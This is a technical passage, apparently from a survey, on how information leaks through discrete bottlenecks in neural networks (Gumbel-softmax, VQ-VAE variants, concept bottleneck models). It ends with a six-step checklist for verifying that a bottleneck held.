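where each U_k is a new random number between 0 and 1, and to choose the option with the largest result. The noise g_k follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution, and with this distribution the procedure selects option k with a probability of exactly π_k. Choosing the largest number has no useful gradient, so the relaxation replaces it with soft weights:

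w_k = exp((ln π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ).

As the temperature τ approaches 0, one weight approaches 1 and the rest approach 0. As it grows, the weights become equal.

When two options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their weights depend only on the temperature τ and the first option's noise value minus the second's. If this difference is 0, the first option's weight is 0.8 at τ = 1 and 0.999999 at τ = 0.1. If it is −2, the first option's weight is 0.35 at τ = 1 and 0.002 at τ = 0.1, so the second option has the larger weight. At every temperature, the first option has the larger weight in 80% of draws.

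Noise makes this a better bottleneck than ordinary soft assignment, but it does not set a fixed limit on the information that gets through. Maddison and colleagues warn that a relaxed choice between n options can communicate far more than log₂ n bits. With two options and τ = 100, if the encoder makes ln π₁ exceed ln π₂ by 50, the first weight is about 0.62 and the noise moves it by only about 0.004. The encoder can send many distinct weights by varying this difference, even though most of them would give the same hard choice. It is again using the scaling loophole, by making its differences large compared with the noise.

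A low temperature pushes such weights so close to 0 or 1 that the decoder can hardly distinguish them. As with hardness, this makes the information difficult to read but does not remove it, because for any τ above 0 the decoder could in principle compute the noisy differences from the weights.

Maddison and colleagues measured the effect in a network that predicts the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half through several layers of binary units. At high temperatures, the units tended to take intermediate values, and the loss was clearly worse with hard units than with soft ones. For units with n options, a temperature of at most 1/(n − 1) rules out this tendency, but the researchers consider this limit conservative for larger n. The best temperatures in their tests were 2/3 for two options, 1 for four and 2/3 for eight, and they did not need to anneal the temperature.

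They also explain that Gaussian noise followed by the logistic function, the combination Foerster and colleagues use, can leave many messages concentrated in the centre of the range, because extreme values of Gaussian noise are too rare. The difference between two Gumbel values has heavier tails, which match the logistic function, so for temperatures up to 1 the messages concentrate at the ends of the range.

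### A case where soft training worked best

*Continuous Relaxation Training of Discrete Latent Variable Image Models* (Sønderby, Poole and Mnih, 2017) applied the Gumbel-softmax to a network modelled on the VQ-VAE. Instead of always taking the code vector nearest to the encoder's output, the network drew one at random, with probabilities determined by the distances. During training, the decoder received a hard choice in one version and the soft weights at a fixed temperature of 0.5 in another. All evaluations used hard choices.

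The soft version scored 4.61 bits per dimension (per colour value) on a standard set of small photographs, where lower is better. The VQ-VAE scored 4.81 in the same experiments and 4.67 in the original paper by van den Oord and colleagues. A comparable network with a continuous code had scored 4.54. The soft version's performance also did not decline when the codebook grew beyond 128 code vectors, while the VQ-VAE performed best at one particular size.

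Sønderby and colleagues' result shows that a decoder can train on soft codes throughout and still work well with hard ones. Van den Oord and colleagues had found that the decoder always inverted a noiseless soft quantiser when they trained a similar network from scratch. Two differences could explain the better result. Sønderby and colleagues added Gumbel noise, and their loss penalised information in the code, which discourages the encoder from raising its differences above the noise. They did not test the two separately or compare the loss with soft and hard codes after training, so it is unclear how much each contributed, or whether the decoder still relied slightly on fine differences in the soft codes.

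Their comparison also suggests that soft training can help the network learn. The VQ-VAE had a fixed capacity and gradually reduced its errors. The soft network began with a low rate, increased it slowly where this lowered the error, and ended with both a lower rate and a lower distortion than the VQ-VAE.

### Training with noise, then retuning the decoder

*Soft then Hard* argues more broadly for using noise in image compression. It argues that the straight-through estimator gives the encoder a biased gradient, and that annealing gives it an unstable one as the temperature approaches zero. Both methods also train the network without randomness, and the paper argues that noise helps regularise the encoder, making it spread its codes smoothly over the available space.

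The first evidence comes from a small experiment in which a network compressed handwritten digits into four coefficients. Adding noise gave the most accurate and varied reconstructions. With the straight-through estimator and with one form of annealing, more digits were reconstructed as other digits, and plots of the coefficients showed a less varied code. This is weak evidence for compressors in general, since the network was tiny, the comparison was mostly visual, and the rate term was only the sum of the squared coefficients.

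Tests on full compressors are more convincing. Replacing noise with the straight-through estimator in a strong compressor made the results much worse, especially at low bit rates, and some runs were too unstable to report. However, Theis and colleagues trained a good compressor with this estimator, so the size of its disadvantage probably depends on the network and training recipe.

Training in two stages remedies the remaining mismatch. The whole compressor first trains with noise for 2 million steps. The encoder is then frozen, and the decoder and most of the probability model train on rounded coefficients for another 500,000 steps. Since nothing before the rounding changes in the second stage, gradients don't have to pass through it, and this stage needs no made-up gradient or soft quantiser.

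The encoder cannot improve in this second stage, just as it cannot in an annealed network after the final switch. But here the encoder has trained under a real limit from the beginning. In the example, noise and a suitable penalty on bits favour y = x over y = 0.1x, so retuning starts from a code that already has two levels.

The paper also trains a small network to predict the width of the noise, Δ, for each coefficient. Training adds noise between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, and the finished compressor rounds to multiples of Δ. The rate formula keeps the network from shrinking the noise to nothing. It uses the probability that a coefficient falls within a window of width Δ, and halving a narrow window roughly halves that probability, which adds about one bit to the rate.

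Together, the two changes reduced file sizes by 8.9% at equal quality for the strong compressor. Most of the gain came from retuning the decoder, and the variable noise added a little.

An appendix reports the effect of the mismatch before retuning. In the strong compressor, PSNR was between 0.26 and 0.50 dB higher with noisy codes than with rounded ones. In a weaker compressor, the difference was between 0.04 and 0.29 dB. Noisy codes can give better pictures because they carry more information, as in the example where the error was 0.0625 with noise and 0.083 without. They also use more bits by the training formula. With both distortion and bits counted, the weaker compressor did better with rounded codes than its training loss predicted, while the strong one did about as well as predicted. Comparing distortion alone can therefore overstate the loss from switching to rounded codes.

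### Noise in place of a codebook

Learned code vectors pose another problem, because the size of the quantisation error depends on where the vectors lie. *VP-VAE* (Zhai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains without a codebook and adds noise about as large as the error a codebook of the intended size would cause.

The method keeps a list of recent encoder outputs. If the list has 8,192 entries and the finished codebook will have 1,024 vectors, each code vector must represent about eight entries. The noise radius is therefore the distance from an output z to its eighth nearest neighbour in the list, multiplied by a constant. The method picks a random point within this radius and usually passes it to the decoder in place of z. If the point lies in a region where encoder outputs are rare, the method may reject it and pass on z unchanged. After training, a clustering algorithm places the 1,024 code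 vectors among the encoder's outputs, and the network uses the one nearest to each output.

Because the noise scales with the distances between neighbouring outputs, the encoder cannot escape it by enlarging its outputs, even without a penalty or a fixed range. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by ten, the distances and the noise both grow tenfold once the list has filled with the new outputs. A loss term also keeps the mean of the outputs near 0 and their variance near 1. In a test without this term, one measure of visual error rose from 0.172 to 0.185, but PSNR improved slightly, so the network did not depend on the term to keep its code readable.

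Zhai and colleagues tested codebooks of four sizes on photographs and recorded speech, always with hard codes and without retuning the decoder. For speech, a standard VQ-VAE failed to train with some codebooks. The table gives the results for 16,384 code vectors. PESQ estimates speech quality and STOI estimates intelligibility, and higher is better for both. FSQ rounds each coefficient to a fixed grid, and SimVQ is a recent method for training codebooks.

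| Method | PESQ | STOI | Equally common codes with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVQ | 1.25 | 0.444 | about 2 |
| FSQ | 2.44 | 0.923 | about 240 |
| VP-VAE | 2.58 | 0.934 | about 750 |

On photographs, SimVQ was as good as VP-VAE or slightly better by some measures, so the main advantage of training without a codebook seems to be that it works reliably on different kinds of data. Even VP-VAE used its speech codebook unevenly, with about 9.5 bits of information per symbol out of a possible 14.

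A simpler variant limits each coefficient to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into a fixed number of levels. It adds noise about as wide as one level in half of the training steps and uses hard codes with a straight-through gradient in the other half. It reconstructed images and speech better than FSQ at every codebook size.

Neither variant limits information as strictly as plain uniform noise does. When the method rejects a noisy point, the decoder receives the encoder's exact output. Exact values are not marked, so the decoder has to treat every value as uncertain, but a high rejection rate would still make the training code more informative than the final one. Accepting every proposed point keeps exact outputs from reaching the decoder. In a test on photographs with 1,024 code vectors, this change made the pictures only slightly worse, raising the measure of visual error from 0.172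 to 0.176.

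## The same failure in models built to reason through human concepts

Concept bottleneck models predict named yes-or-no concepts, then predict a label from those concepts alone. Researchers often test them on CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs. In Koh and colleagues' version, each photograph comes with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and the label is one of 200 species. The encoder turns a photograph into one number between 0 and 1 per concept, which should be the probability that the concept applies. The decoder predicts the species from these 112 numbers.

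If the decoder in a model built to reason through human concepts uses a concept for anything beyond what its name means, people can't follow the model's reasoning or reliably improve its predictions by correcting wrong concepts.

A hard model rounds every probability to 0 or 1 before passing it to the decoder, while a soft model passes on the probability itself. The models can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the decoder separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the decoder then learns from the encoder's outputs. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the label loss plus the concept loss multiplied by a concept weight.

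### A message inside a probability

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The encoder gives "red wing" a probability of 0.81 for the first species and 0.93 for the second. Both round to "yes", which is correct and does not distinguish the species. But a decoder with a threshold at 0.87 can tell the species apart every time. The concept now carries an extra bit, although a person looking at the two numbers would see only a small difference in confidence.

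Joint training favours this message. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer. If the encoder outputs 0.93 for both species, the concept loss is 0.073. Lowering the output for the first species to 0.81 raises the average concept loss by 0.069, to 0.142, but cuts the label loss from ln 2, or 0.693, to almost 0. The total loss therefore falls unless the concept weight exceeds about 10. At higher weights, the encoder can move the two numbers closer together. With 0.92 and 0.93, the total loss falls for weights up to about 128. The decoder must then magnify a smaller difference, which it can do for the same reason that it can undo soft rounding.

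A compressor writes whole numbers to its file, so a decoder that depends on soft values fails as soon as the compressor is used. Concept models often keep their concept values soft after training. The decoder then receives the same kind of input as it did in training, so there is no discretisation gap and the failure may never show. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is difficult to detect because it does not directly affect performance. In one of its examples, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it predict the label "male".

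The leak shows when someone corrects a concept by hand. Setting "red wing" to 1 overwrites the 0.81, and because the decoder assigns everything above 0.87 to the second species, it now misclassifies the first. Such corrections affect these models in the same way that switching to hard codes affects a compressor.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts record. If the encoder also encodes signs of spread in the number for the grade, a clinician who corrects the grade unknowingly changes the information about spread too.

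### Tasks that the concepts cannot solve

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from tasks in which the true concepts contain no information about the label, so a model that uses only the concepts can do no better than guess. Mahinpei and colleagues designed such a task in 2021 with handwritten digits. Their model had only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and had to decide whether a digit was odd or even. They removed all 3s and 4s, so both concepts were always false. The soft model still classified about 69% of the digits correctly.

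*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) explains this result with points in a plane. Four clusters lie at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper or the lower pair, and the labels from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Each pair contains both labels, so knowing the concept does not help predict the label. But the encoder's probability that a point belongs to the upper pair rises with height. If this probability is the logistic function of twice the height, the four clusters receive about 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98, so a decoder can tell them apart.

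The table compares soft and hard versions of the same models. The second column is the accuracy to expect from the true concepts alone.

| Task | From true concepts | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 50% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Clusters to which no concept applies | 50% | 98.1% | 47.4% |
| Odd or even, without 3s and 4s | about 50% | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Odd or even, all digits | about 60% | 64.2% | 59.6% |

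In the last row, the concepts determine the answer only for 3s and 4s, which make up a fifth of the digits. The rest are left to chance, so the expected accuracy is 60%. The hard models closely match the expected accuracy in every row, and the soft models exceed it.

The decoder in these tests assigned each point the most common label among its three nearest neighbours. Such a decoder passes no gradient back, so the encoder was trained only to predict the concepts, not to send the decoder any other information. Its probabilities still preserved part of the input's structure, and the decoder used it. *GlanceNets* (2022) describes a test that separates the two steps. The model first learns the concepts "4" and "5" without any label task, and a new classifier is then trained to tell odd from even among the other digits using only the two concept values. Leakage can therefore arise without joint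 training, although joint training also rewards the encoder for it.

Hard concepts fail when uncertainty is informative. In another task, the clusters with label 0 lie on top of each other, so nobody can tell which concept value applies, and a probability near 0.5 is a good sign of label 0. The soft model reached 99.7% accuracy and the hard one 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty and try to preserve it by running the encoder repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounding each result, and giving the decoder the average. This raised accuracy to 95.2% on this task and left it at 49.7% on the four-cluster task, as it should. But when the clusters overlapped only slightly, this method reached 59.5%, compared with 99.5% for the soft model.

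An average of many rounded answers can still take many values. The encoders tested leaked nothing noticeable through that average, but another encoder might.

### How much information leaks

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the label y when the true concepts c are already known:

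I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. In the example with red wings, knowing the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the probability as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. By this definition, the useful uncertainty in the overlapping clusters is also leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a similar definition but compares the soft concepts with their hard versions.

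Makonnen and colleagues estimated the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the leak. The estimate fell as the leak shrank in nearly every setting, but it was sometimes negative, even though the true amount of information cannot be. It is therefore better for showing trends than for proving that a small leak exists.

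Parisini and colleagues instead measure how much more each predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

They average this score over the concepts, and a second score averages how much the concepts reveal about each other. To show that accuracy cannot replace such measures, they picked pairs of models with almost the same accuracy but different leakage. The last column of the table shows how far each model fell short of a decoder trained on the true concepts, even after all the model's concepts had been corrected. "Raw scores" are the encoder's outputs before the function that turns them into probabilities.

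| Data and model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy table, probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Toy table, raw scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, concept weight 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes, concept weight 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3D scenes, concept weight 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
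| 3D scenes, concept weight 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last two models make no mistakes on the concepts or the labels, but one of them predicts the labels badly when given the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the label score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

A higher concept weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, which fits the calculation for red wings. Removing some of the concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using too simple a decoder increased it in 7 of 9. For example, a decoder that only adds up weighted concepts cannot compute "exactly one of these two applies", but an encoder can compute it from the image and store the answer in one of the probabilities.

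A low score does not prove that a model reasons through its concepts. The label score measures one concept at a time, so it misses a message that can be read only from two concepts together. A model can also score low by bypassing its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of only 0.002 for an architecture that predicts the label from the image instead, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept model.

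Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the training objective, which requires each concept's number to predict the concept but does not prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. In one of their tests, models had to name the shape of an object from concepts that reveal little about it. The ordinary soft model was right 99.9% of the time, while two kinds of model that pass on only yes-or-no answers were right 24.2% of the time. The soft model's concept values also removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about a feature of the scene that had no bearing on the label, so some of the leaked information does not help with the task.

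### Training on the wrong concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) tests whether a model needs its concept labels to be correct. Park gives each training image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and combinations but are no longer related to the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing.

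On a set of small photographs with 100 classes and 892 concepts, guessing gives 1% accuracy. A hard model and Park's model, which also uses yes-or-no concepts, both scored 1%. A third model, which uses random scores to represent dependencies between concepts, reached 5%. A label-free model, which takes its concepts from a language model and its concept values from a network trained on images and captions, reached 65.3%. It scored 64.8% with the right concepts, so having them did not improve its accuracy. Park did not include an ordinary soft model in this test.

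Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain how this can happen. Many label-free models start from a frozen image network, whose output is a list of numbers f. One matrix, A, turns f into concept values, and another, B, turns these into labels. The result, B·A·f, is the same as applying a single matrix to f. If A preserves enough of f, training can choose B so that the product classifies well whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues obtained more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of photographs with either random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as the "concepts".

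To remedy this, they add a non-linear layer to the encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. They write that this forces predictions through the concepts. But the concept values remain continuous, so a non-linear encoder can still leak information, as Lockhart and colleagues' models did.

### Why discrete does not mean legible

Rounding the concepts limits how many bits pass through, but not what the bits represent. The 112 bird concepts can carry up to 112 bits, and identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6, so an encoder could use eight of the concepts as a code for the species. If those eight were right half the time and the other 104 were always right, average concept accuracy would be 96.4%. Park's hard model has a concept accuracy of 95.2% on these birds. There is no evidence that it contains such a code, but its accuracy does not rule one out.

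Only the concept loss makes a bit represent the concept it is named after. The codebook networks in the earlier sections have no such loss, and their codes are fully discrete but mean nothing to a person. In Park's shuffled test, the hard model had 892 bits available and needed fewer than seven to identify the class. It probably stayed at chance because the concept loss outweighed the benefit of using the bits as a private code for the class, so a lower concept weight might have given a different result.

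Researchers disagree on whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues hold that, by definition, a hard model with independent training cannot leak, since its encoder never learns from the labels. Makonnen and colleagues, citing Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), write that hard concepts do leak, though less than soft ones.

Both can be right, because a hard encoder makes mistakes, and the mistakes may depend on the label. Suppose two equally common species both lack a hooked beak, but the encoder wrongly detects one in 30% of examples of the first species and never in the second. The true concept doesn't distinguish the species, but a decoder that predicts the first species whenever the encoder detects a hooked beak, and the second otherwise, will be right 65% of the time. The decoder can learn this pattern in sequential or joint training, but not in independent training, where it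 learns from the true concepts. The information is then still present in the code, but the decoder has not learned to use it.

An encoder can also predict a concept correctly from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that encoders with high concept accuracy do not necessarily use the part of the image that shows the concept. If birds with black crowns usually have black throats, an encoder may predict a black crown from the throat, and rounding its output does not prevent this.

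### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts cost little accuracy when the concepts are sufficient for the task. The table shows Park's results for label accuracy before any corrections.

| Data | Soft | Hard | Latent classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 67.5% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 69.6% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 39.3% | 38.0% | 40.0% |

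When the concepts are not sufficient, accuracy can drop sharply, as in the shapes task, where it fell from 99.9% to 24.2%. A leak would have supplied the information that the concepts lacked. Training a hard model jointly also brings back the problem of missing gradients, which Park handles by using the straight-through estimator with a relaxation.

Independent training doesn't reward the encoder for leaking information, and it prevents the decoder from adapting to the encoder's outputs. How much accuracy this method loses also depends on the concept list. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that a model trained this way with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly.

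Another remedy regains accuracy by letting the concepts inform each other. An ordinary hard model predicts every concept separately, so correcting one leaves the others unchanged. Park's model assumes that each image belongs to one of K hidden classes, each with its own typical combination of concepts. Suppose two hidden classes of faces are equally likely. People in the first wear earrings with probability 0.9 and a necklace with probability 0.8, and in the second these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The model initially gives the necklace a probability of 0.5. If a user confirms the earrings, the first class becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the probability of a necklace rises to

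0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The decoder in Park's model still receives only yes-or-no concepts. After five corrections per bird, the model identified 96.9% of the species correctly, compared with 76.8% for the ordinary hard model and 87.5% for an earlier method that uses a full covariance matrix to describe dependencies. For 900 concepts, the earlier method's concept layer needs 104 million parameters, while Park's needs about 240,000 with ten hidden classes. Park's training steps took about two to three times as long as the ordinary hard model's, and they take longer as the number of hidden classes grows.

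Dependencies also spread a user's mistakes. When a fifth of the corrections were wrong, Park's model had an average accuracy of 82.3% over the whole series of corrections, slightly below the ordinary hard model's 83.0%. Giving Park's model the user error rate raised its average accuracy to 93.7%.

Almudévar and colleagues keep the concepts soft but penalise extra information. Their method pulls each concept's value towards 3 for yes and −3 for no, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The fixed targets discourage the encoder from scaling up the values to make the noise relatively small. At the strictest setting, accuracy on the task with shapes fell to 24.9%, about the same as with hard concepts. Accuracy on birds fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On ordinary photographs with ten classes, the method barely changed the leak. The concept values removed 18.5% of the uncertainty about attributes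 outside the concept list without the penalty and 17.6% with it.

### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody knows in advance every concept a task will need. A model restricted to an incomplete list is inaccurate, and surveys suggest that people value accuracy above interpretability. He therefore proposes to control leakage, which he calls benign as long as the extra information covers what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the code that a correction changes.

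To encourage this, he added a term to the loss that measures the label error when all concepts have their true values, so the decoder has to work with corrected concepts. He tested it on a model with the same 22 bird concepts and 500 additional unnamed numbers. The model correctly identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independently trained model, and predicted the concepts almost as well. Correcting its concepts improved its predictions further, so a model can have leakage and still benefit from corrections, contrary to what many papers had claimed.

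The defence is less convincing on interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, and that his model does not look worse by the usual ones. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two decoders. On average 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two models trained from different random starts. But this comparison leaves out the smaller weights, and 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Both models had the 22 concepts available, so the gain of 26 percentage points must come from something else.

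He also argues that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete. An incomplete list can't fully explain the true label, but it can fully explain a model's prediction. The independently trained model is often wrong, but its prediction always follows from 22 named probabilities, so a reader can check how it arose. In the leaky model, part of every prediction may come from numbers that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, which is reasonable if the user knows that it is partial. Users can at least see this when the unnamed numbers are kept separate from the concepts, but not when the extra information is hidden in the value for "red wing".

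Espinosa Zarlenga notes that his two conditions do not guarantee safe corrections, because the result also depends on the decoder. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proves that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even if the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

Correcting a model's concepts can make its predictions worse. Suppose the label equals the concept, the encoder gets the concept wrong in 10% of images, and an unnamed number flags exactly those images. A decoder that reverses the concept in every flagged image always predicts the right label. If a user corrects the concepts but the flags stay in place, the decoder reverses the corrected concepts and gets 10% of its predictions wrong.

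The additional loss term discourages such decoders, but only for when a user corrects every concept. Verghese and colleagues found that it did not reliably prevent harm when users corrected only some concepts, as is normal for a model with hundreds of them. They added a penalty for each successive correction that raises the label error. Together, the two terms made harmful corrections considerably rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy, but did not eliminate them.

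## How to check that the bottleneck held

A network that leaks information through its bottleneck can have a lower training loss than one that doesn't, so you can't tell from the loss alone whether the bottleneck held. The six steps below also examine the codes. Those that take the least effort come first, and only the last needs extra training.

### Step 1: State the limit in bits

The check needs a limit on how many bits one code may carry, written down before training. For m symbols of L levels each, the limit is m log₂ L bits, so 16 binary symbols may carry 16 bits. A compressor that rounds to whole numbers has no fixed limit, so the check uses the size of the files it writes instead.

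The next step is to calculate the same limit for what the decoder receives during training. With hard quantisation, this matches the limit in use. With independent uniform noise of width 1 on outputs confined to a range of width w, it is log₂(1 + w) bits per coefficient. The design passes if the training limit is finite and close to the limit in use, and fails if there is no finite limit, as with soft quantisation without noise. Failure means that a leak is possible, and the later steps show whether the network uses it.

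Counting the distinct values that one symbol takes over a few thousand examples helps check whether the program implements the design. A one-bit symbol should take two values, and if it takes thousands, soft values are reaching the decoder. The count is useless if noise is added to the symbol, because almost every value will then be different.

### Step 2: Test hard codes at every checkpoint

The bottleneck can be checked at each training checkpoint by measuring the network's error twice on the same examples, once with the training codes and once with hard codes. The safest way to run the hard-code test is to write the codes to a file as integers and rebuild the decoder's input from that file alone. The network passes if the two errors fall together and stay close, and fails if the error with training codes keeps falling while the error with hard codes stalls or rises. Agustsson and colleagues'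 controller uses the gap between the two errors to set the hardness of the quantisation, and Foerster and colleagues made the same comparison with rewards.

A single test at the end can miss a gap that was large for much of training. In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) tested networks of logic gates every 500 training steps. In one setting, the hard version's accuracy was as much as 24 percentage points below the soft version's during training, but only 0.6 points below at the end.

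Both measurements should come from the same checkpoint. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, instead subtract the hard network's best accuracy at any time in training from the soft network's best. Suppose the soft accuracy peaks at 98% when the hard accuracy is 75%, and the hard accuracy later peaks at 97.5%. This definition gives a gap of half a point, although the gap was 23 points when the soft accuracy peaked. The definition is useful for choosing a network to deploy, but it can hide a period in which the bottleneck did not work.

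It is worth measuring the accuracy gap between the soft and hard versions on both training and new examples, because it can be larger on either. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained logic gate networks on small photographs in ten classes. The soft and hard versions were both 100% accurate on the training pictures, but scored 52.04% and 50.72% on new ones. With 100 classes, the gap was larger on the training pictures (3.05 points) than on new ones (0.76 points).

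### Step 3: Compare the training error with the lowest error the bits allow

A limited number of bits puts a floor under the error. In the earlier example, x is uniform over a range of width 2. With L levels, the best code divides this range into L equal intervals and the decoder answers with the midpoint, which gives a mean squared error of

(2/L)² / 12 = 1/(3L²).

The lowest achievable error is 1/3 with no bits, 1/12 with one bit and 1/48 with two. If the code is supposed to carry one bit and the training error is below 1/12, more than one bit has reached the decoder. The inverting decoder has an error of 0, so it fails this check.

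An error above the floor does not rule out a leak. With y = 0.1x, a half-trained decoder might have an error of 0.2, which is above 1/12. But every hard code in this network is 0, so the code carries no bits and the relevant floor is 1/3, which is above 0.2. The floor for a particular encoder is the error that results from grouping the examples by hard code and answering with each group's average. No decoder that uses only the hard codes can do better on those examples. This works only if there are many more examples than codes, since a group with one example has an error of 0.

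If a network encodes many values of x together, the lowest possible error is smaller. At one bit per number, the Shannon lower bound from information theory is 0.0585, compared with 0.083 when each number has its own code. An error between these two figures proves a leak only if the numbers are encoded separately.

A code with L values can distinguish at most L classes, so accuracy on K equally common classes cannot exceed L/K. The impossible tasks for concept models are an extreme case, where the best possible accuracy is that of guessing.

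For photographs, nobody knows the exact floor. A similar network with hard codes from the start provides a rough reference, but beating it is only grounds for suspicion, because the reference network may have trained badly. Another option is to train the same bottleneck on random bits, for which the floor is known. If a network sends n random bits through a code of R bits, the share p that it gets wrong must satisfy

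1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) ≤ R/n.

A network that reconstructs 20 random bits from a 10-bit code must get at least 11% of them wrong on average. If it gets only 5% wrong, it is leaking extra information through the bottleneck. This shows that the design allows a usable leak, but not that the network trained on photographs has one.

### Step 4: Move codes within one rounding cell

A rounding cell is the set of values that round to the same level. One check is to find two examples whose soft values at some symbol lie in the same cell, swap those values, and run the decoder again. The swap leaves the hard codes unchanged, so if the decoder uses only the hard code, its output will not change. Swapping values is better than inventing new ones because the encoder produced the swapped values.

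With y = 0.1x, the inputs x = 0.5 and x = 1 both have the hard code 0. If their soft values are swapped, an inverting decoder outputs 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so it fails the check.

Most decoders are smooth functions, so moving a symbol within its cell normally changes the output slightly. Moving the same symbol to the next level gives a change to compare this with. If the within-cell change is a hundredth as large, it is probably harmless. If the two are similar in size, the decoder is using information that rounding will remove.

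### Step 5: Look at where the codes lie and how steep the decoder is

One check is to plot the encoder's outputs before quantisation. A healthy plot shows values spread over several levels, with few near the midpoints between them. Values crowded around a midpoint are a warning, as with y = 0.475 + 0.05x. Values that all lie close to a single level are also a warning, because the encoder is using no other level, even though the values look well quantised. The outputs of y = 0.1x, for example, are never more than 0.15 from 0.

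The next step is to measure how fast the decoder's output changes with its input. The decoder needs a slope of up to 148 to return x from y = 0.1x at a hardness of α = 5, although x covers a range of only 2. The decoder for the midpoint arrangement needs a slope of only 2.8, which is not unusual. The plot and the slope therefore have to be considered together, and neither proves a leak without the earlier steps.

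### Step 6: Freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder

One check is to copy the network, freeze the encoder, give the decoder new random weights, and train it on hard codes until its error stops falling. The new weights matter because the old decoder may be extremely steep, which slows retraining.

The encoder passes if the new decoder comes close to the floor or to the reference network. It fails if the new decoder does no better than a constant answer. In the earlier examples, the encoder y = 0.475 + 0.05x passes with a retrained decoder, but y = 0.1x fails and has to be retrained with a working bottleneck. The original decoder leaked in both cases, so a pass shows that the encoder can be kept but doesn't show that the bottleneck held.

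### Rounding messages that agents learned as real numbers

Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, ran a rounding test on agents that had never trained with a discrete code. A sender sees a picture and sends a message of 16 or 64 numbers between 0 and 1. A receiver then has to pick out the picture from 64 candidates, where chance accuracy is 1.6%. The agents use seven existing image networks, which stay frozen, and only the small layers that write and read messages are trained. Average accuracy was between 95.3% and 99.3%, depending on message length and which agents trained together.

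Continuous messages are easier to train, so the researchers tested whether they could train with them and discretise afterwards. When they rounded every number in the test messages to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to near chance at every rounding threshold they tried, both for agents trained in pairs and for those trained in larger groups.

Comparing the training accuracy with its ceiling would not have predicted this. In each batch, every one of the 64 pictures is the target once, and the receiver always picks the same picture for the same code. It can therefore be right only once for each distinct code in the batch. If K codes are equally common, the highest possible average accuracy is

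(K/64) · [1 − (1 − 1/K)⁶⁴].

Sixteen rounded numbers allow 65,536 codes and a ceiling of 99.95%, so high accuracy during training was no evidence of a leak.

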